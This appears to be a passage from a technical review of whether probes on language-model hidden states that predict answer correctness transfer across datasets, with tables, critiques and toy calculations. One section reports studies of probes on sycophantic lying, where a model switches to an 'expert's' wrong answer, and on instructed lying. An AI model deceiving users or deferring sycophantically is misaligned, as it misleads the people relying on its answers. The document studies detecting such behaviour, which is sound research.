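| Winobias | Resolve a pronoun despite gender stereotypes | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | Resolve a pronoun using common sense | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| NLI | Decide if one sentence follows from another | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
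| Math | Solve arithmetic problems | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Classify film reviews | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA with documents | Answer from a supplied text | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions with documents | Answer from a supplied text | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On the three factual datasets, even a probe trained on the target dataset beats the baseline by only 0.07 to 0.10. A probe that transferred perfectly from TriviaQA to Movies would gain only 0.07, so a small gain on these datasets doesn't mean that the probe has lost its signal.

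The baseline is easy to beat on the common-sense datasets because it is close to chance. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.60 on Winogrande would be 0.12 above the lowest-logit baseline but slightly below the best untrained method, so some of the apparent transfer between common-sense tasks could depend on which baseline Orgad's team subtracted. A score well above 0.65 on these datasets would be better evidence that the model has internal information about correctness than a similar score on trivia, because the output probabilities contain so little of that information.

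The very high scores in the last column may also set an unfair standard for transfer, because some of them could come from cues that exist only in one dataset. In NLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. If the model is usually wrong when it answers "neither", a probe at the exact answer can predict errors by detecting which label the model gave. Something similar may explain a strange result for the base version of Mistral on NLI. The average logit and average probability of its answer tokens are both meant to measure confidence, but the logit had an AUROC of 0.93 while the probability had an AUROC of 0.02, which means it almost always ranked wrong answers above correct ones.

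Winobias sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, and language models tend to choose the profession that fits a gender stereotype. A probe could predict many errors by detecting sentences that go against the stereotype. Neither this cue nor the previous one would help with trivia, so losing them in transfer is weak evidence about whether the datasets also share a more general signal.

### Reversed signals counted as successes

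Orgad and colleagues scored each transferred probe by

$$\max(\mathrm{AUC},\ 1-\mathrm{AUC})$$

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 on the target counts as 0.8. They chose this measure to include cases where a signal has the opposite meaning on another dataset. The 37% to 41% accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated facts would become 59% to 63% by the same rule.

This is reasonable for testing whether the probe's direction contains any relevant information about the target, but less so for testing whether it is a general signal, which should point the same way on every task. It also doesn't suit a developer, who would trust the wrong answers unless they had some graded examples from the new task to detect the reversal.

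Under this rule, no pair can score below 0.5, and even a useless probe will average slightly above it. With 650 test questions, about the number in Math, and half the answers correct, a probe that scored answers at random would average about 0.52. This weakens the finding that most pairs beat chance.

The rule can only raise scores, so the finding that few probes beat the baseline still holds. Even fewer would have beaten it with ordinary AUROC. But the rule does weaken the finding about shared skills, since some of the successful pairs within a group could be reversals.

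### Matching the baseline and repeating it

Orgad's team inferred that most of the transfer came from information already available in the logits. Subtracting AUROCs can't establish this, because two scores with similar AUROCs can detect different mistakes. For example, one might detect wrong dates and the other wrong names.

A transferred probe may still be useful when its AUROC is lower than that of token probability, for example 0.70 against 0.75. Its usefulness depends on how much the two scores overlap, which can be tested by combining them.

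To see how much this could matter, assume that each score follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives $d_1=0.74$ for the probe and $d_2=0.95$ for token probability. If $r$ is the correlation between the scores among answers that are all right or all wrong, the best weighted sum has

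$$d^2=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2r\,d_1d_2}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation between the two scores | AUROC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.78 | 0.75 |

The subtraction gives −0.05 in all four rows, but the probe adds a useful 0.05 to token probability in the first row and nothing in the last.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A probe may beat the baseline using only information about the output probabilities, if it combines them more effectively than taking the lowest logit does. The subtraction therefore shows whether a developer should replace token probability with a transferred probe, and for most pairs the answer is no. It doesn't show whether using both would be better, and finding good weights for the combination might itself require graded answers from the new task.

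In another experiment, Orgad's team sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A model that gives many different answers to a question usually assigns each one a low probability, so on trivia the probe and the baseline probably detect many of the same errors.

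The pattern was different on Winobias, where the probes' AUROC for consistent errors was 0.79 to 0.90, even though token probabilities detected mistakes poorly. The probes must have been using some other signal, though it could have been the stereotype cue.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose the best of the 30 answers to each question. This made the models more accurate, by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of TriviaQA questions they usually got wrong. Question difficulty can't explain the gain, because the probe chose among answers to the same question. But the team trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the ability to compare answers transfers to other datasets.

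### From school mathematics to competitions and logic

Mathematics datasets can be used to test transfer to harder problems while keeping the kind of work similar. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six reasoning models, which often reach an answer, question it and try again. They used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" to split each model's working into attempts, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer from each one. The probe, a small neural network that was often reduced to a linear classifier, used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the attempt.

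The three mathematics datasets are GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and AIME (problems from a harder competition). The fourth, KnowLogic, has multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
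| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |
| Target dataset | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |

Probes transferred almost perfectly between GSM8K and MATH in both ranking and calibration. On AIME they still ranked answers fairly well but were poorly calibrated, probably because so few of the answers were correct. About 71% of the attempts in the GSM8K training data were correct, and 77% in MATH. The share on the AIME test set was only about 12%, as calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall of the AIME-trained probe.

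If all the calibration error on AIME was overconfidence, the GSM8K probe's average confidence was about 37% and the MATH probe's was about 40%. In that case, both probes' scores fell a lot on AIME but were still too high, much like those of Damani's model on obscure facts. The share of correct answers in training doesn't fully explain the calibration error, because the KnowLogic probe had the worst calibration on AIME even though only 44% of the attempts in its training data were correct.

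The AIME rankings are uncertain because the test set had only 30 problems. There were 323 attempts, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The KnowLogic probe's lead over the MATH probe could easily be due to chance.

Zhang's team did not compare the probes with token probability or with simple features of the model's written reasoning, such as the number of attempts so far. When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the problem is probably hard for it, so this number could predict errors on all three mathematics datasets. The good transfer between GSM8K and MATH is useful for a developer even if the probes rely on such features, but it is weak evidence that the model internally represents whether its answers are correct.

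Results for the other models show how much transfer can depend on the model. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | KnowLogic to MATH | MATH to KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
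| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

For the distilled models, transfer between logic and MATH generally improved with size. In the two largest, probes trained on logic ranked MATH answers about as well as probes trained on GSM8K did. These results suggest that transfer between logic and mathematics is much better in larger models, although Zhang and colleagues concluded from the 8B Llama model that it is unreliable. Scores from probes trained and tested on the same dataset are not a dependable upper benchmark here, because the paper prints identical ones for the five other models.

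QwQ-32B is the exception and, unlike the distilled models, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. For this model, a probe trained on MATH performed close to chance on GSM8K, although one trained on KnowLogic did well on MATH. GSM8K may be a poor test for QwQ-32B, since even the probe trained on GSM8K classified nearly every answer as correct.

### Transfer in one direction

Several of these pairs seem to transfer better in one direction than in the other. With the 8B Llama model, a logic-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.74 on MATH, while a MATH-trained probe had 0.63 on logic. This looks one-sided, but logic errors were hard for any probe to detect, and even the logic-trained probe reached only 0.67. A fairer measure is how much of the margin above chance each transferred probe keeps, compared with a probe trained on the target:

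$$\text{margin kept}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}-0.5}$$

| Pair of datasets | Mathematics to logic | Logic to mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and KnowLogic | 76% | 71% |
| GSM8K and KnowLogic | 35% | 84% |

By this measure, transfer between MATH and logic was about equal in both directions, but transfer between GSM8K and logic was still one-sided. This may be because GSM8K problems are so similar to each other that a probe can rely on cues specific to them, while a probe trained on logic has to learn something broader. If so, probes trained on MATH, which is more varied, should transfer to logic better than probes trained on GSM8K, and they did.

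Transfer between CH-Wang's summaries and restaurant descriptions also looks one-sided, with an F1 of 0.06 in one direction and 0.65 in the other. But a cut-off that doesn't suit the new task could produce that difference even if the probes ranked outputs equally well in both directions. Orgad and colleagues also found asymmetric transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics, and could not explain it. If two tasks shared exactly the same signal, and probes trained on either task learned only that signal, transfer should be equally good in both directions relative to the ceiling. One-way transfer suggests that at least one of the probes learned something else too.

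### Stopping a wrong solution early

A transferred probe could also save computation by stopping a model when it is unlikely to reach the right answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) trained a probe to estimate the probability, after every token, that the finished solution would be correct. They labeled every token in a training solution with the grade of the solution's final answer. During use, the model stops as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold.

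Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini both answered almost 90% of GSM8K problems correctly. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, Qwen answered 43% correctly and Phi-3 only 16%. Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the solutions that the model was allowed to finish. With a probe trained on OlympiadBench and a threshold that stopped 90% of solutions, selective accuracy was 91% for Qwen and 64% for Phi-3. The best alternative method reached 75% and 34%.

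A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but in both directions the transferred probe beat every alternative. Davidov and colleagues suggest that the probes learned general properties of the hidden states that predict success, rather than surface cues from one dataset.

The alternatives to the new method were a similar probe applied at a single point, a prompt asking the model whether it could answer, and a version of the model fine-tuned to abstain. Each made one decision per solution, whereas the new method could stop a solution at any token, so its advantage may come partly from having more chances to stop.

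Those extra opportunities also make the method sensitive to length. If the estimate were pure noise and fell below the threshold at one token in every thousand, the method would stop 18% of 200-token solutions and 63% of 1,000-token solutions. Davidov and colleagues cite evidence that wrong solutions tend to be longer, so even a useless probe could raise selective accuracy on both datasets. A comparison with a rule based on length alone would show how much of the transfer length explains.

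### Shared neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same parts of a hidden state predict success on different datasets. They treated each number in the hidden state as a neuron and trained a probe to predict whether the model would solve a problem. They then removed the neurons the probe weighted least. Fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as the full set.

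In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most important neurons for GSM8K, MATH500 (a sample of MATH problems) and ARC's science questions overlapped much more than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than successful transfer of a probe, because two probes could rely on the same neurons but give them opposite signs, and each would then rank the other's dataset backwards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap might arise because some neurons have unusually large values on any text.

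They also used a probe trained on mathematics to choose the top 1% of these neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, then switched them off. The table shows how this affected the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
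| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Reasoning performance dropped sharply while recall hardly changed, which fits Orgad's division of tasks by skill. The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to solve reasoning problems, but not that it uses them to predict whether it will succeed.

The same work also tested question length alone as a predictor. Across four models and two datasets, a probe using the selected neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for the simple linear probe from *No Answer Needed*. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length beat the selected neurons on both datasets. This is a reason for caution about any probe that makes its prediction before the model answers, because a probe that had learned only to measure length would transfer between two mathematics datasets if longer problems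 were harder in both.

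## Whether different tasks share one correctness direction

If a model represented correctness along the same direction for every task, linear probes trained on different datasets should all learn roughly that direction and transfer well. In Orgad's pairwise tests, they mostly did not transfer well. But a probe trained on one dataset also learns cues specific to it, so a shared direction could exist even when probes transfer poorly.

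In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one probe on dozens of datasets at once and concluded that a universal direction may exist. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared separately trained probes and concluded that each task has its own direction.

### Training on 41 datasets

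Liu and colleagues first trained a logistic regression probe for LLaMA2-7B-chat on one dataset, TruthfulQA, and tested it on eight others. It was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged only 54% on the others, where chance is 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight.

They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. The probe could be trained on 41 of them, which covered 14 tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, fact checking and reading comprehension. The other eight datasets belonged to three held-out tasks: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The researchers supplied right and wrong answers for each dataset. The wrong answers were usually incorrect options from multiple-choice questions or plausible falsehoods written by GPT-4.

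The probe used the outputs of attention heads, the components within each layer that move information between tokens. Liu's team trained a small probe on each of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads, picked the one or two heads that worked best for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one vector. They then trained a single linear probe on that vector.

The table gives the accuracy of the version that uses the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong answer. The baseline for each dataset is either asking the model or applying a cut-off to the answer's probability, whichever does better.

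| Held-out dataset | Task | Better baseline | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Short answers | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| TriviaQA | Short answers | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| SciQ | Short answers | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| XSum | Summaries | 67.0% | 75.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Story Cloze | Sentence completion | 65.7% | 73.1% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 56.5% | 59.5% |
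| COPA | Sentence completion | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 67.1% | 70.5% |

The pooled probe beat the baseline on seven of the eight datasets, but by no more than two points on short-answer questions, the task closest to those studied in most work on confidence. Two of those datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were not entirely new to the probe, because its training pool included versions of them with longer answers.

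The gains on summaries were larger, but they may partly reflect writing style. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries and also the false answers in some training datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's falsehoods. Adding the CNN/Daily Mail summaries to the training data raised the logistic regression version's accuracy on XSum only from 64% to 66%, but training on every dataset, including XSum itself, raised it to 90%. This jump suggests that XSum contains a strong cue that the other datasets lack.

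Results also varied between models. The pooled probe averaged 77% on Mistral 7B, almost 13 points above the stronger baseline. On LLaMA2-13B-chat it averaged 74%, only one point above the score from asking the model.

The variety of the training data mattered more than its volume. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. One possible explanation is that each dataset mixes a shared signal with its own cues, which average out as more datasets are added. But adding datasets also makes it more likely that one resembles the held-out task, which would help even without a shared signal.

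The probe's design is consistent with that second explanation. One head might detect false summaries and another false trivia answers, and a linear probe on the joined vector could add the two signals, so that its single set of weights contains several separate detectors.

Liu's team also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat to judge the same training examples, then applied the original logistic regression probe to the fine-tuned model's internal activity without retraining the probe. Its accuracy on the held-out tasks rose from 69% to 75%, close to the fine-tuned model's own 78%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened signals the probe was already using, rather than creating new ones.

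### Comparing the directions of separate probes

Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models wrote themselves and had a judge model grade them. This is closer to how a developer would use a confidence estimator. They used seven datasets: Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD for general knowledge and reading, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for arithmetic word problems. Their main results come from logistic regression probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and they found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini.

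Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but poorly between factual questions and the biology or mathematics datasets. To find out why, Azizian's team calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of probe directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs.

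More similar probes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a transferred probe lost. This evidence is weaker than 42 combinations of training and test dataset would suggest, because they all come from the same seven probes.

Azizian's team calls pairs with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for many values in this range. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even a cosine of 0.3 would suggest that two probes share something, though it might not be correctness.

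The team also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. These ranked answers as well as ordinary probes did, but for most pairs of datasets, the dimensions they used overlapped by less than 15%. The overlap was more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap is weak evidence of separate signals, because when several dimensions carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and two probes could keep different ones. Training two sparse probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is the same.

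### Six probes cannot replace the seventh

Azizian and colleagues next trained probes on six datasets and tested them on a seventh. Whichever dataset they held out, these probes did substantially worse on it than a probe trained on it directly. A more flexible model, which could route each answer among 16 small neural networks, did no better. It fell short of the directly trained probe even when the researchers chose its settings using the held-out dataset.

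They also tried to rebuild the missing probe from the other six. If the six probes have weight vectors $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_6$, the rebuilt probe is

$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

They used graded answers from the held-out dataset to choose the six numbers $\alpha_i$. The resulting direction still performed worse than a probe trained freely on that dataset, so the best direction for the held-out task must lie partly outside the span of the other six. The task therefore has some signal of its own, though it may still share some with the other tasks.

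Adding the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. But only directions that partly oppose each other interfere. Seven copies of the same direction would add up to that direction, so the sum would also match joint training.

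The leave-one-out results matter in practice even if the geometry is uncertain. Azizian's team wanted to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen dataset. They compared the probe's default cut-off with one set by conformal prediction, which uses graded examples and guarantees an error rate if new data resemble those examples.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
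|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average but not on every dataset. The stricter method, which allows for differences between tasks, stayed below 30% even at the 80th percentile, but it rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers.

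### A pooled probe for unrelated tasks

A toy example shows what pooling can and cannot reveal. Suppose a hidden state has three dimensions, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. On task A, right answers average 2 higher than wrong ones on $x$ and the same on $y$ and $z$. On task B they differ only on $y$, and on task C only on $z$.

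A probe trained on task A uses $x$ and has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.92$ on that task, with $\Phi$ as before. It performs at chance on the other tasks. A probe trained on A and B together uses $x+y$. On task A, $y$ adds noise, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers from 2 standard deviations to $2/\sqrt2=1.41$ and lowers the AUROC to $\Phi(1)=0.84$. The same holds for task B.

| Probe | Task A | Task B | Task C |
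|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, uses $x$ | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on B, uses $y$ | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Trained on both, uses $x+y$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The pooled probe works on both of its training tasks, A and B, even though they share no direction. The lack of a common signal shows up only when the probe is tested on task C, so a researcher who tested it on just A and B could easily conclude that the model has one.

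This is why the scores of Kadavath's four-task head on its four training tasks are not evidence of a general signal, while its score on GSM8K is relevant. Similarly, Azizian's joint probe, trained on all seven datasets, shows only that one probe can serve several tasks. Azizian's leave-one-out probes and Liu's pooled probe test for a shared signal, because their training data excluded the target task.

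A change to the toy case shows how Liu's and Azizian's results could both be right. Suppose that on every task, right and wrong answers differ by 1.2 along a direction common to all tasks and by 1.6 along a direction unique to that task. The total gap is still 2, because $1.2^2+1.6^2=2^2$, so a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on the task it was trained on. Probes trained on two different tasks have a cosine similarity of $1.2^2/2^2=0.36$.

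If a pooled probe gives $n$ training tasks equal weight, the gap it sees on an unseen task is

$$\frac{1.44}{\sqrt{1.44+2.56/n}}$$

The gap grows with $n$ because the unique directions matter less as the pool gets larger. The next table gives AUROCs for both versions of the toy case.

| Tasks in the pool | Nothing shared, trained tasks | Nothing shared, unseen task | Partly shared, trained tasks | Partly shared, unseen task |
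|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 41 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Liu's team found that adding tasks improves transfer. Azizian's main findings are that probes for different tasks have cosines below 0.5, that leave-one-out training falls well short of training on the target task, and that no combination of six probes can score above 0.77 on the seventh task. We would expect all of these results if the tasks shared a direction that accounts for part of the signal on each, so Azizian's findings don't rule one out.

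A probe can do well on an unseen task even if its training tasks do not share a correctness direction. If right and wrong answers differed along $x$ on both task A and task C, a probe trained on A and B would do well on C because C resembles A, even if B had nothing in common with either. Liu's held-out tasks therefore seem to share something with at least part of the pool, but the results do not show that all 17 tasks share it.

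### Joint training after a failure to transfer

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that every dataset contains a clear correctness signal, but that probes transfer poorly because the direction a probe learns from one dataset doesn't suit the others. Like Liu's team, they supplied the right and wrong answers.

Their probes first compress the hidden state with partial least squares, which keeps the few directions that vary most closely with the labels. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They then trained on three of the four datasets and tested on the fourth (leave-one-out). The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

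| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Leave-one-out training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

For the three largest models, AUROC rose by 0.23 to 0.42 on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Both datasets were unseen, so an $x+y$ probe for unrelated tasks could not have produced these gains. The GPT-2 models gained little, but they were also the only models without instruction tuning, so the difference may not be due to size.

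The comparison changes both which datasets the probe is trained on and how many. TruthfulQA is unusual because its wrong answers are common misconceptions. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are more ordinary, and a probe trained on SciQ alone might transfer to CommonsenseQA as well as the joint probe does. If so, the gain would come from training on a similar dataset, and joint training would be unnecessary.

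An untrained method also did well on these datasets. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.95 on SciQ, 0.93 on FEVER and 0.93 on CommonsenseQA. Joint training fixed the probe's transfer, but the probe's average AUROC of 0.905 was still slightly below the untrained method's 0.94. On TruthfulQA, however, the untrained method did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48.

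A detector can also be much better at judging supplied answers than the model's own. On CommonsenseQA, a detector for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.96 on supplied answers but 0.69 on answers the model had generated. This gap appeared within a single dataset, so good transfer between sets of supplied answers may be weak evidence of how well an estimator will work on a model's real mistakes.

### Below chance on HaluEval

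The TruthfulQA probes did much worse on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08. Cho and colleagues treat this as a clear example of a signal that is present but lies in a different direction.

That can't fully explain the result. A score as low as 0.18 means that the probe was detecting something closely related to the labels, but with the sign reversed, as happened with Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated facts.

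Probes trained on HaluEval may be detecting a surface cue. One such probe on the smallest GPT-2 reached 0.98, while probes on the same model reached only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. GPT-2 is unlikely to answer HaluEval's questions so much better than science questions. HaluEval's right and wrong answers probably differ in some visible way, such as wording or length, that even a weak model represents clearly. If so, the dataset is a poor test of whether tasks share a correctness direction.

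Cho's team left HaluEval out of the joint-training averages, so the gains on SciQ and CommonsenseQA don't show that pooling fixes the reversal.

### Broad and narrow directions in one model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that some directions in a model separate true from false in many domains, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain mixes these directions, so it may fail in other domains even if a broad direction exists.

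One study tested whether different tasks share a correctness direction in Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. This is direct evidence that the kinds share something, because the probes were not trained on the kind they were tested on.

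The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs near 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The results were similar when they used only questions the model had first answered correctly. In that version, every lie was also a wrong answer, so the probes missed the kind of mistake a confidence estimator should catch.

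For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies because they went against this instruction. With these labels, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the instruction would have an AUROC of 1, so a result near 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, so its direction was partly reversed there.

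How much the domains share also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B, and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers fitted the probes with stronger regularisation.

### What the joint probe adds

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains, including both kinds of lying and three existing tests of deception. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that broad directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

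The joint probe has the same problem as the $x+y$ probe. Cross-validation kept the test examples separate from the training examples, but every test domain was also a training domain. The joint probe lost less accuracy than the toy version, but very strong separate signals could explain that without a shared direction. If three tasks each had a gap of five standard deviations along unrelated directions, a probe trained on one task would have an AUROC of almost 1.00 on it, and a probe that added all three directions would still reach 0.98 on each task. A better test would leave sycophantic lying out of the joint training and then measure the probe on it.

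Ying's team found stronger evidence by removing a series of directions that worked across many domains, then training new probes on what remained. These probes could still separate true from false within their own domain but were near chance in most others. This shows that narrow directions exist alongside whatever the domains share.

They also erased the information that predicts one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. Those probes still worked perfectly on their own domains but stopped transferring to some of the others. This suggests partial overlap, with two kinds of truth sharing directions that a third lacks. A simple model of this overlap gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one common direction or to directions specific to one domain.

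### Right angles without separate signals

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether probes share a signal. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including some with almost perfect transfer. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The reason is that cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, while hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Ying's team replaced it with a version that takes this variation into account, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

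$$\mathrm{Cos}_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The ordinary cosine is 0, but the Mahalanobis cosine is $(100-1)/(100+1)=0.98$. Both probes depend almost entirely on the first dimension, so they give nearly the same scores.

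The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a transferred probe gives almost the same scores as a very accurate probe trained on the target task, it will rank the answers almost as well. The measure also requires such a target-trained probe, so a developer couldn't use it to predict transfer to a task that has no graded answers.

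Low cosines are weak evidence of separate signals, including in Azizian's work. Cho's experiments also suggest this. Reducing Qwen2 7B's hidden states from 3,584 dimensions to five raised the AUROC of a TruthfulQA probe from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, so the extra dimensions had added noise that hid a transferable signal. The failures in Azizian's leave-one-out tests are unaffected, since those tests measure transfer directly.

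### Whether the model uses the broad direction

Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what a model answers. They added each one to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the gap in log probability between right and wrong answers changed on 1,024 factual questions. Narrow directions increased the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The broad direction reduced it by 0.07.

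One reason could be that the broad direction's training data included sycophantic lying as well as factual statements, while the test was purely factual. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the broad direction may be a superposition of narrow ones, with only the narrow ones affecting the model's answers. Like $x+y$ in the toy case, it would then be useful for monitoring the domains it was trained on, but it would not be a single signal that the model uses to represent truth.

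## Whether the estimator needs the model's own internal states

A model has privileged access to its own correctness if its internal states help predict whether it will be right better than an outside observer can. Successful transfer does not show this, because a probe might be detecting something any model with broad knowledge could judge from the text, such as how famous the person in a question is. The control is to train an outside model on the same text and correctness labels and see whether it predicts equally well.

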